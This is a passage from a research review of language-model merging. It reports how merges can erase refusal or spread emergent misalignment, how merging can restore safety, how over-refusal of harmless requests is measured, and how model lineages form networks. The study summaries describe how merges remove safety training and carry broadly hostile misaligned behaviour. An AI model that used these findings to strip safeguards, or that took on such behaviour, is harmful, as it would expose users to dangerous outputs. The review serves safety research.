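All four merges kept most of the refuser's resistance to harmful requests, but they could no longer classify how harmful a request was. A test of refusal alone would have missed this failure. The merges also refused between 19 and 27 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 7 per cent for the base model.

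Every merge scored below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four levels. One likely reason is that the merges often failed to name a level, as the base probably did when it scored 0.3 per cent. If so, part of what they lost was the tendency to answer in the right format, and the experiment can't show how much of the underlying recognition remained.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of classification to the difference in size between the two updates. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000, and in each layer the refuser's task vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. Where they had opposite signs for an individual weight, the refuser's sign prevailed 73.5 per cent of the time. TIES favours larger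 changes, which helps to explain why it destroyed classification more thoroughly than averaging did.

To test this, the researchers retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. If update size were the whole explanation, classification should have recovered. Instead, it fell slightly further under averaging and SLERP, to 10.5 per cent, and was 0.4 per cent under TIES. DARE with TIES reversed the original pattern, with classification rising to 20.0 per cent and refusal dropping to 29.2 per cent, about the same as in the untouched base.

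Update size therefore seems to influence which behaviour survives the merge, but it doesn't explain why the merges lost classification so easily. The smaller training set also weakened the refuser, whose refusal rate was 77.0 per cent before merging, so the experiment changed more than the size of the update. Classification may also depend on precise weight changes and stop working when averaging halves them. Adding the classifier's task vector to the base at half strength, with no second donor, would test this.

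### Merging back toward the pretrained model

An assistant usually starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text. Further training turns it into an assistant and teaches it safe behaviour, but also makes it overconfident in its answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to undo this overconfidence by merging instruction-tuned assistants with the pretrained models they came from.

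An equal merge of the pretrained and assistant versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.1 per cent on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 42.4 for the pretrained version and 39.8 for the assistant. The average gap between the merged model's confidence and its accuracy was half as large as the assistant's.

On ToxiGen, a hate speech test on which higher scores are safer, the assistant scored 86.4 and the pretrained model 43.2. A merge with 90% of its weight on the assistant scored only 58.2, losing about two thirds of the safety gain, while its score on a separate test of instruction following barely fell, from 77.1 to 76.2. The equal merge scored 43.3 on ToxiGen, practically the same as the pretrained model. A developer who chose that merge for its accuracy and confidence would have lost the whole safety gain on this test without noticing.

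The scores barely changed between the pretrained model and the equal merge, which suggests that these models may have given the same answer to nearly every item. If so, the test reveals little about how they differ. It does show a clear loss between the assistant and the first merge.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that this is acceptable because anyone can already download the pretrained model, which they call a "Safety Floor", and a merge with an assistant is always at least as safe. Their own results for Qwen2.5-7B contradict the claim that a merge is never less safe, though the differences are small. The pretrained model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, while all nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. Several merges also scored slightly higher than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score means more risk.

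Hammoud and colleagues' results show that a merge can score lower on safety than any of its parents. Their three-parent merges scored about 16 points below the least safe parent. Those parents were separate fine-tunes, so this doesn't prove that a merge between an assistant and its own base could fall as far. But because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, there is no mathematical reason to expect the merge to be at least as safe as its least safe parent.

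Treating the base as a floor also has a practical problem. The pretrained Gemma model scored 19.4 on following instructions, and the merge closest to the assistant scored 76.2. Even if the two were equally prone to producing harmful text, the merge would be far better at following a malicious user's instructions. Comparing them on toxicity and hazardous knowledge doesn't measure this added risk.

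By contrast, *BYOL* (2026) reports merges that preserved safety scores. To improve Google's Gemma-3 in Chichewa and Māori, the researchers trained language specialists and merged them with the original assistant. The merges closely matched the assistant on two tests of toxicity and one of social bias, while the unmerged specialists scored worst. Merging may have done less harm here because the specialists had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the pretrained parent in the previous study. However, all three safety tests were in English, so they don't show whether the merges behaved equally safely in Chichewa or Māori.

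### Merging personalities

Refusal is only one part of a model's character that training can change. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested whether merging can pass on personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations that showed a high or low level of one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, and calculated a task vector for each of the ten resulting models. Another model then scored the merged models' answers to interview questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

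When the researchers added one vector to the base, the strength of the trait correlated with the merge coefficient at above 0.9. Agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. Coefficients above 1 made the trait more extreme than in the fine-tuned parent, and a model with very low agreeableness became openly insulting. Merging can therefore strengthen an unwanted disposition as well as weaken it.

The traits also transferred horizontally, into other fine-tunes of the same base model. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised a Korean model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44, even though the vector came from English conversations. The low-extraversion vector had much less effect, lowering the score only to 3.00. A model trained to role-play as Beethoven became more outgoing, and a model that could interpret images described them differently. These were strong interventions, since the researchers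 used a coefficient of 1.4 for the personality vector and only 0.6 for the recipient's own fine-tuning.

Merging five traits at once gave much weaker control. The average correlation between coefficient and trait fell to about 0.58, or 0.65 with DARE. The personality vectors were similar, probably because they all contained changes related to conversation in general, and this similarity made it harder to adjust one trait separately.

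Subtracting a personality vector was even less successful, and did not produce the opposite personality. In Sun and colleagues' results, subtracting low-trait vectors left all five traits below the unmodified model's level, although they write that it raised them. Subtracting high-trait vectors also lowered all five. Some of the altered models replied that, as AIs, they had no feelings, so subtraction seems to have removed part of their general ability to talk about themselves.

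These scores measure how a model describes itself and how it writes. They don't show whether a disagreeable model would also refuse fewer harmful requests or act against its users.

### Merging misaligned models

Training on a narrow kind of bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model on the wider behaviour. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested how merging affects it, using adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice.

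How much misalignment survived a merge depended on whether the other parent was also misaligned. Merging the medical and financial adapters kept between 83 and 96 per cent of the broad misalignment expected from the parents, at every ratio tested. Merging a misaligned adapter with a harmless one in equal parts kept about 1 per cent. The learned shortcuts described earlier followed the same pattern.

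Merging reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced narrow bad advice. With 40 per cent of the weight on a harmless adapter, the Qwen medical model kept 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its broad misalignment. The difference was statistically clear in 22 of the 28 combinations of four misaligned adapters and seven mixing ratios, and it was never reversed. A developer who tested such a merge only with general questions might conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous answers about medicine.

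Zhou and Rodolà usually scaled the harmless adapter to the same size as the misaligned one, which made the mixing ratios easier to compare. Without this scaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of bad behaviour when it made up only a tenth of the merge. This fits the idea that a larger update can dominate a smaller one, though that idea didn't explain all of Choudhary's results.

When a harmless adapter was given a tenth of the weight, a linear merge of the Qwen medical model kept 85 per cent of the broad misalignment and DARE kept 86 per cent, but TIES kept only 48 per cent. Song and Zheng cite evidence that DARE's random dropping may reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour, but this result doesn't support that. TIES isn't a reliable filter for bad traits either, because it also removed more of the narrow trained behaviour than the linear merge did. A method that weakens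 traits the parents don't share will also weaken refusal if only one parent has it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also merged misaligned adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, adding together four that were each trained on a different domain. Nadaf then measured how much more probable a set of misaligned answers became. Three of the four adapters raised that probability more on their own than the merge did.

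The probability a model gives to misaligned answers is a poor guide to its behaviour. Training on a mixture of harmless data raised that probability almost exactly as much as the merge did. But when a judge read the models' free-form answers, the model trained on the four kinds of bad data was misaligned in 26.9 per cent of them, and the model trained on harmless data in 1.0 per cent. Zhou and Rodolà checked their judge against a second model and a human reader, and their judged answers are better evidence of what a merge passes on. Their experiments covered only adapters, so merges of complete models might behave differently.

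### Why the results differ

Importantly, the studies differed in whether the donor had inherited the recipient's safety training. Ma's mathematics adapter was fine-tuned from the aligned recipient, so it started with the recipient's refusal behaviour. Hammoud's specialists lacked the safety training of the assistants they were merged with, but Hammoud and colleagues still used each assistant as the base when calculating the specialist's task vector. Such a vector includes both the specialist's skill and the reversal of the assistant's safety training.

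In the two-weight example, the aligned model A is at (1.4, 2.0) and the medical model B is at (0.9, 2.6). B's task vector is (−0.1, 0.6) when measured from their shared base, and adding half of it to A gives (1.35, 2.3). The vector is (−0.5, 0.6) when measured from A, and adding half of that gives (1.15, 2.3). The second weight gains the same amount of medical training either way, but the first weight loses five times as much of the change that made A safe when the vector is measured from A.

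Mistral's response to the mathematics donor suggests that the recipient's own alignment also matters. The merge coefficient matters too, and its effect is often uneven. The donor without refusals barely changed Llama's harmful-response rate at a coefficient of 0.2 but tripled it at 1. For Gemma, a one-tenth step toward the pretrained model removed most of the gain on ToxiGen. A study that tests only one coefficient can therefore make a pair of parents look safe or unsafe to merge, depending on the coefficient chosen.

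The studies use tests of very different difficulty. Hammoud and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 8.5 per cent of unsafe requests harmfully, whereas Ma and colleagues found a rate of 48.3 per cent for the next version of the same model. Because the requests and judges differed as well as the model versions, scores cannot be compared across studies. The most informative comparison is between a merge and its own parents on the same test.

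## Merging used to add or restore safety behaviour

The donor model can also supply safety behaviour. Fine-tuning an assistant for medicine or mathematics often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, and merging it with an aligned model can restore those refusals with little compute.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces the examples in the new data. If those examples are all conversations between patients and doctors, none of them trains the model to refuse to write malware. Fine-tuning can then overwrite the weights behind refusal without making the model any worse at reproducing the new examples, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

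Refusal seems especially easy to lose because it depends on a small part of a model's computation. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that one direction in a chat model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) largely controls refusal. Erasing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that alignment mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

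Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. Its harmful-response rate rose from 0 to 30 per cent on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and from 1 to 39 per cent on a second list, HEx-PHI. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, still left the AdvBench rate above 22 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model to write function calls raised the AdvBench rate to only 0.8 per cent, so the damage depends heavily on the data.

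### Averaging a fine-tune with its aligned parent

Farn and colleagues repair the model by averaging it with the assistant it came from:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned model + λ × fine-tune

They tried nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on the new task, without considering safety. The table shows some of their results, with harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI.

| Model and task | Task score, fine-tune | Task score, merge | Harmful (%), aligned | Harmful (%), fine-tune | Harmful (%), merge |
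|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 57.5 | 57.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 88.1 | 89.4 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The merges kept the new skill and removed much of the damage to Llama. Qwen gained less, partly because fine-tuning had damaged it less and partly because its aligned parent already complied with 9 per cent of the requests. Averaging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions. The medical scores measure only how closely answers resemble those of real doctors, so they are weak evidence of whether the advice was correct.

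Merging Llama's medical fine-tune by SLERP left a harmful-response rate of 24.3 per cent, six times the rate for the linear merge. The two methods give almost the same weights when the parents are this similar, so the gap probably comes from different choices of λ. A developer who chooses λ by task score alone may therefore leave much of the damage to safety unrepaired.

The donor here is the recipient's own parent, so no trait passes between lineages. The method is closer to crossing a plant back to its ancestor, as in Gilestro's ancestor merging, and it can restore only traits the lineage once had.

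### Adding an alignment vector to a specialist

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) transferred safety horizontally, between sibling models trained from the same pretrained base, Llama-3-8B. The donor was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned assistant, and the recipients were a medical and a financial specialist. Their method, MergeAlign, uses task arithmetic to add the donor's and recipient's task vectors to the base, each with a coefficient of 1.

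In the two-weight example, this gives (1.3, 2.6), which keeps three quarters of the aligned model's change to the first weight and all of the medical change to the second. Hammoud and colleagues instead measured the specialist's vector from the assistant, so adding it reversed part of the assistant's safety training. This may help explain why MergeAlign preserved safety better than their merges did.

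The medical specialist responded safely to 67.8 per cent of the prompts in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and to 29.7 per cent of a set of prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. The merged model scored 99.7 and 98.3, about the same as the aligned donor, while the average score on five medical tests fell only from 61.4 to 61.3. After merging, the financial specialist improved from 79.7 to 99.7 on BeaverTails and from 53.0 to 97.9 on the provocative prompts. Its financial average fell slightly, from 74.5 to 74.1, but individual scores changed more. The score for questions about financial reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, and the score for judging the tone of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

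Thakkar and colleagues also trained the medical specialist directly on preferences between safe and unsafe answers. This raised its BeaverTails score to 81.5 when they trained an adapter and to 89.6 when they trained every weight. They used only a small public dataset, whereas the merge drew on Meta's much larger alignment effort.

Coefficients below 1 gave worse results, as expected if averaging dilutes a trait that only one parent has. MergeAlign also made a Qwen2.5 coding specialist safer with little loss of skill, but it made the Qwen2.5 mathematics specialist both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, though that alone would not explain why the model became less safe.

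### Repairing only some layers

Averaging whole models also weakens useful changes in layers where fine-tuning did no harm. SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, tries to avoid this by treating each layer separately:

1. Train a second adapter for the same assistant on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of safe answers to harmful requests.
2. For each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference is the change that alignment made.
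3. Project the fine-tuning update onto the directions in that difference, and calculate the cosine between the update and its projection.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, blend that layer's update with the one from the safe adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

The next table compares SafeMERGE with Farn and colleagues' method of averaging whole models. The task is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the harmful-response rates come from the DirectHarm list.

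| Model | GSM8K, fine-tune | GSM8K, whole-model merge | GSM8K, SafeMERGE | Harmful (%), original | Harmful (%), fine-tune | Harmful (%), whole-model merge | Harmful (%), SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
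| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE did better on both measures for all four models, but only SafeMERGE used extra safety data, so the comparison favours it. Three of the repaired models were safer than the original assistants, so part of the improvement must come from new safety training rather than from restoring what fine-tuning had removed. The 11-point loss of mathematical skill in the Qwen-2.5 average also looks avoidable, since Farn and colleagues choose λ by task score and would normally reject a mixture that lost so much skill.

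The layer test can detect that an update has moved away from the directions alignment used, but not whether it strengthens or undoes alignment. Reversing an update also reverses its projection, which leaves the cosine unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues therefore overstate the test when they write that it catches updates opposed to the safety direction. An update's direction is still more informative than its size. When the researchers chose layers of Llama-3.1 by how far their weights had moved, the GSM8K score fell to 42.1 and the harmful-response rate was 17.4 per cent.

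### Separating conflicting updates

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, a different team from Ma, Shi and colleagues, work with individual weights. They argue that methods such as TIES keep the largest changes, which may not be the ones that matter for safety, and that safety and skill often need different changes to the same weight. Their method has three steps:

1. Locate. Run example questions through the base and each fine-tune, and score every weight by multiplying its value by the effect that a small change in it has on the error. Keep the highest-scoring weights in each model.
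2. Elect. For each fine-tune, keep only the weights that scored highly in both the fine-tune and the base.
3. Disjoin. Remove any weight that more than one fine-tune has elected, then add the remaining changes to the base.

If both fine-tunes in the two-weight example elected the first weight, the method would avoid a collision by discarding both changes to it, and the merge would be (1.0, 2.6).

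The table shows merges of an assistant with one specialist. Harmful-response rates come from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and the skill tests are GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEvalPack for code.

| Pair | Harmful (%), assistant | Harmful (%), specialist | Harmful (%), merge | Skill, assistant | Skill, specialist | Skill, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 21.5 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
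| Llama-3-8B, code | 21.5 | 61.3 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 42.7 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 54.8 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 50.3 |

The coding merge was safer than either parent and kept most of the specialist's skill. The mathematics merges were much less useful. The Llama merge scored far below both parents on GSM8K, and the Mistral merge was no better than the assistant alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues say their method preserves 95 per cent of utility and give a GSM8K score of 52.4 as an example, but that score comes from a merge of three Llama models and is only about two thirds of the mathematics specialist's.

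One of their experiments suggests that the third step, which made the Mistral merge safe, also removed nearly all of its advantage in mathematics. Without that step, the merge scored 72.9 on GSM8K but complied with 63.0 per cent of harmful requests.

### Mixing data or merging models

A developer who wants several good traits in one model can also train it on a mixture of data instead of merging models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. From each of two assistants, one Llama and one Mistral, they trained five models, each on a different kind of preference data, and merged the five in various ways. They also trained single models on three mixtures of the same data.

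The table compares the mixture and the merge that scored highest overall. Higher is better throughout. Salad-Bench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests.

| Test | Llama-3, start | Llama-3, mixture | Llama-3, merge | Mistral, start | Mistral, mixture | Mistral, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (average) | 58.8 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
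| Honesty | 53.5 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Salad-Bench | 91.2 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| OR-Bench | 27.0 | 50.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama, the mixture was more helpful and was safer on Salad-Bench, while the merge was more honest and refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench. On Mistral, the merge was more helpful and safer, and the mixture was more honest, but the merge still refused fewer harmless requests.

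Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is generally the better approach, but this depends on the method. The best merge used their own technique, which splits each task vector into directions, as TSV-Merge does, and varies how many it keeps in each layer. On Llama, task arithmetic and TIES improved the overall score by 2.8 and 0.5 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the best mixture. The mixture's figure is slightly too high, because its printed harmlessness average doesn't match its two test scores. Recalculating from those scores gives about 9 per cent, still well above task arithmetic and TIES.

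### Costs and limits

All four repair methods need an aligned relative with the same architecture. Popular model families usually include one, but a specialist model trained from scratch has none. SafeMERGE also needs safety data, and LED-Merging needs example questions for each trait.

A merge that copies a donor's refusals could also copy its reluctance to answer harmless questions, and testing only on harmful requests would not reveal this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which supplied the safety in MergeAlign, is the same assistant that started with only 27.0 on OR-Bench. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured both effects when they strengthened refusal by editing weights directly. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, refusal of harmful requests rose from 90.4 to 99.3 per cent, but compliance with harmless ones fell from 98.6 to 91.4. Compliance fell by one point or less in the three larger Qwen2.5 models,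 but by more than three points in Llama-3.2-1B and about two in Yi-6B.

Most of the evidence also comes from fixed lists of direct requests. Farn et al. and Djuhera et al. did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Ma, Shi et al. found that a merged model's results on a fixed list did not predict how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a repaired model may be less robust than its score suggests.

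### Whether a safety vector transfers like a gene

A resistance gene can protect many kinds of bacteria. A safety vector would be comparable if it worked in models with different skills, sizes and ancestors. There is good evidence that it can work across different skills. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety of a copy of an aligned assistant, then trained an adapter to make the copy behave like the original again. They attached the adapter's most useful layers to four fine-tunes of the same assistant, trained on different tasks such as sorting news stories and answering yes-or-no questions. For each fine-tune, they adjusted only one number per layer, using a few safety examples.

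They repeated this for five assistants. The average harmful-response rate was 32.2 per cent for the original assistants, 39.9 after fine-tuning and 28.4 after the repair, while task accuracy stayed at 90.1 per cent. The benefit ranged from 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. On BeaverTails, the repair lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 49.6 to 34.6 per cent with the final adjustment and to about 36 per cent without it, so nearly all of the benefit came from reusing the same adapter unchanged.

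Both judges found that the adapter reduced harmful answers, but the absolute rates are much less certain. Before the repair, the main judge marked about 43 per cent of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes as harmful. A second judge found only 80 harmful answers in a sample of 2,400, or 3 per cent, and 11 after the repair.

Transfer between models of different sizes is harder. An adapter's layers must match those of its recipient, so Wang and colleagues made a separate adapter for each assistant, including the two sizes of Qwen2.5. In their main experiments, Abu Shairah and colleagues likewise calculated a separate safety direction for each model they edited, including four sizes of Qwen2.5.

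Transfer between model families needs a translation step. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that safety vectors from Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models reduced unsafe images when mapped into image generators. Larger Llama and Mistral donors preserved image quality better but left more unsafe images, while the size of the Qwen donor made almost no difference. These vectors steer a model's activations as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. The results suggest that different models represent safety in related ways, even though their weights can't be exchanged directly.

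A gene can work in a distant species partly because nearly all organisms translate DNA into protein by the same code. Model families have no such shared code, and a weight's position in one family doesn't indicate its role in another. Among fine-tunes of a single assistant, a safety adapter behaves much like a plasmid carrying a resistance gene, since developers can add the same adapter to models with quite different skills. To give the trait to models outside that group, they have to extract it again or find a way to translate it.

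## Whether model lineages form a tree or a network

A tree allows only one parent per model, so it can't accurately represent merged models, although developers often describe a base model and its descendants as a family tree. Biologists have the same difficulty with gene transfer, and anthropologists have it with customs that spread between peoples. A tree can still be a useful summary if this kind of mixing is rare or stays within small groups.

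### Counting the joins

A lineage graph has a node for each model and an arrow from each parent to each model derived from it. The graph is a tree if one node, the root, has no parent and every other node has exactly one. Several trees make a forest. The arrows can't form a cycle, because a developer can only derive a model from one that already exists, so every lineage graph is a directed acyclic graph. Such a graph can also contain reticulations, which are nodes with several parents, where lines of descent join.

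A graph is a forest if it has exactly N − C links, where N is the number of models and C is the number of connected components. With no links, each model is its own component. Each link between two components reduces their number by one, so it takes N − C links to leave C components. Any further link joins two models that are already connected, which closes a loop and gives some model an additional parent.

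Suppose a base model has two fine-tunes, A and B, and a developer merges them. The lineage graph is connected and has four models and four links. A tree of four models has only three links, so this graph is not a tree. The extra link exists because the merged model has two parents.

The rule needs an addition if A and B come from different bases. The graph then has five models, four links and one component, exactly like a tree of five models, although the merge still has two parents. Its second parent joined two families instead of closing a loop. Counting the roots, R, as well as the links, E, covers both cases:

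links that close a loop = E − (N − C)

links that join separate families = R − C

all additional parents = E − (N − R)

### The dispute over the tree of life

By the 1990s, biologists had used RNA from ribosomes, which all cells have, to draw a universal tree with three main branches: bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes (which include animals and plants). In *Phylogenetic Classification and the Universal Tree* (1999), the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle argued that the history of life might not be a tree. Trees built from other genes often differed from the RNA tree, and most bacterial and archaeal genomes seemed to contain genes from several sources. If gene transfer between lineages was common and affected every kind of gene, there would be no single tree for better methods to find.

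Defenders of the tree reply that some genes rarely move between lineages and that these genes largely support the same tree. In 2003, Emmanuelle Lerat, Vincent Daubin and Nancy Moran studied 205 genes shared by 13 species from the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and found that all but two were compatible with one tree. In 2006, Francesca Ciccarelli and colleagues built a tree of 191 species from 31 genes that occur in nearly all organisms, after discarding a few that showed signs of transfer. Tal Dagan and William Martin called the result "the tree of one percent", because 31 genes make up only about 1% of a typical bacterial genome.

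Both sides can accept these numbers, because they disagree mainly about what the tree should describe. A bacterium has one parent cell, so cell divisions form a strict tree no matter how many genes the cells exchange. A core of rarely transferred genes may preserve a record of that tree, but it reveals little about where the other genes came from.

A merged model has no equivalent of the single parent cell from which a bacterium descends. When two models are averaged equally, there is no basis for calling either one the main parent. Keeping only one parent per model still turns a lineage graph into a tree, but for equal averages the choice of parent is arbitrary.

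Many biologists now use networks instead of choosing between a tree and no tree. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (Solís-Lemus, 2026) describes how researchers first used networks to display disagreements between gene trees, and later built explicit statistical models of events such as hybridisation and gene transfer. These models take far more computation to fit than trees, and the data may not be enough to tell two networks apart.

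### The same dispute about culture

In the 1948 edition of *Anthropology*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber drew the tree of life with branches that only divide, and beside it a tree of culture whose branches also grow back together. A people can adopt crops, stories or religious practices from neighbours they are not closely related to.

In *Are Cultural Phylogenies Possible?* (1997), Robert Boyd, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, William Durham and Peter Richerson set out four possibilities:

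- Cultures are isolated from one another, much like species.
- Each culture has a core of traditions that stay together, while other customs come and go around it.
- A culture is a collection of smaller units, each with its own history.
- Customs mix so freely that no lasting unit exists.

In the first case, a single tree describes the whole culture. In the second, it describes only the culture's core, which resembles the biologists' argument about core genes. In the third, each unit may have its own tree, but no single tree describes the whole culture.

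Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani tested how tree-like cultures are in 2006. They used the retention index, which measures how well traits fit the best available tree:

retention index = (g − s) / (g − m)

Here s is the number of changes the tree requires, m is the smallest number possible on any tree, and g is the largest. If three of eight societies make a certain kind of pot, m is 1 and g is 3, so a tree that needs two changes scores (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. The average score was 0.59 for 21 cultural data sets and 0.61 for 21 biological ones, so the two kinds of data were about equally tree-like.

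This is weaker evidence against borrowing than it seems, because in simulations published in 2010, Charles Nunn and colleagues found that rapid change lowers the index more than borrowing does. A low score may therefore mean only that customs change quickly, and a fairly high score does not rule out a lot of borrowing.

Linguists once had a similar choice between a tree, in which languages split cleanly, and a "wave model", in which neighbouring dialects share innovations in overlapping patterns. *Temporal Phylogenetic Networks and Logic Programming* combines the two. It finds a tree that fits nearly all the data, then adds a few horizontal links for contact between languages. *Progress on Constructing Phylogenetic Networks for Languages* (2023) suggests that a tree with added contact links may be enough for families such as Indo-European. The links still matter because borrowing between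 languages is frequent, yet many well-known studies fitted trees without allowing for it (*Lateral transfer in Stochastic Dollo models*, 2016).

### From a tree of names to 1.86 million models

*On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023), an early attempt to draw a tree of language models, used hierarchical clustering to group 15,821 models from Hugging Face based only on the strings of letters their names shared. This method produces a tree from any data, so the tree shape is not evidence about ancestry. Gao and Gao acknowledge that theirs is not a true evolutionary tree and that its larger groupings are unreliable.

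Laufer and colleagues traced model families using the parents that developers had recorded for 1.86 million models. One family, descended from an IBM Granite model, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies, whose weights are rounded to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children. A family like this is a tree if none of its members are merges.

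Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they compared the traits of related models, so that comparison covers a forest with 191,072 fine-tuning links. When they measured the depth of families, they included merges but counted only the first parent listed, and some lines reached nearly 40 generations. Their results therefore describe how traits change along single lines of descent and can't show how tree-like the whole population is.

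Shared traits would be a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that models resemble their siblings more than their parents, because fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction. If the changes were random, a model should resemble its parent more. For example, about 15 per cent of derived models had a different licence from their parent, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single order, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Two models may therefore share a licence or a language because their developers independently made the same choice.

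Laufer and colleagues compare merging to families joining by marriage and suggest that it could eventually connect nearly all models in one huge component. This would require developers to combine models from different families, because merges between fine-tunes of one base only add loops within that family.

### The Model Atlas

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, treat the population as a directed acyclic graph from the start, because merges break the tree structure that earlier methods assumed. The part they present has over 63,000 models, 28 components and over 65,000 links. A forest with 63,000 models and 28 components would have 62,972 links, so about 2,000 links close loops. Because both totals are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,000, which is still only a few per cent of the links.

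Merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Language model families are also deeper. Over 96 per cent of vision models were one step from the root, compared with 55 per cent of language models, and more than 5 per cent of language models were at least five steps away. People who build on other people's fine-tunes have more opportunities to merge them. The difference in merging may be smaller outside Hugging Face, because many hobbyists share merged image generators on the website Civitai.

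Horwitz and colleagues also measured a model's influence by adding its downloads to those of all its descendants. Merged language models had on average 30 per cent more influence than siblings that were not merges. The researchers caution that this relationship is not causal. Developers tend to choose good models as parents, and a few very popular merges could raise the average.

A later study gives a different impression of how often merges become the basis for further work. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, looked at what developers built in the 90 days after a model appeared, and calculated

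(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number of new models derived only from the model in question, Z the number derived only from its parents, and Y the number derived from both. If three models build on the new one, two on its parents and one on both, the score is (3 − 2) / 6, or about 0.17. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, so developers usually kept building on the parents. Fine-tunes scored higher than merges overall.

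This is consistent with the result on influence, since a widely downloaded model may have few descendants. The score also puts merges at a disadvantage, because models derived from any of a merge's parents count towards Z. A merge with three popular parents could lead to as much new work as a fine-tune and still score lower.

### Newer counts of merges

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models from January 2025. They could identify how developers had made 150,044 of them, and classed 13,641 of these (9 per cent) as merges using keywords such as "merged" and "fusion" in configuration files, tags and names. The true share may be lower, because developers also use "merged" for a model whose adapter they have permanently added to its own base, which brings in no second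 lineage.

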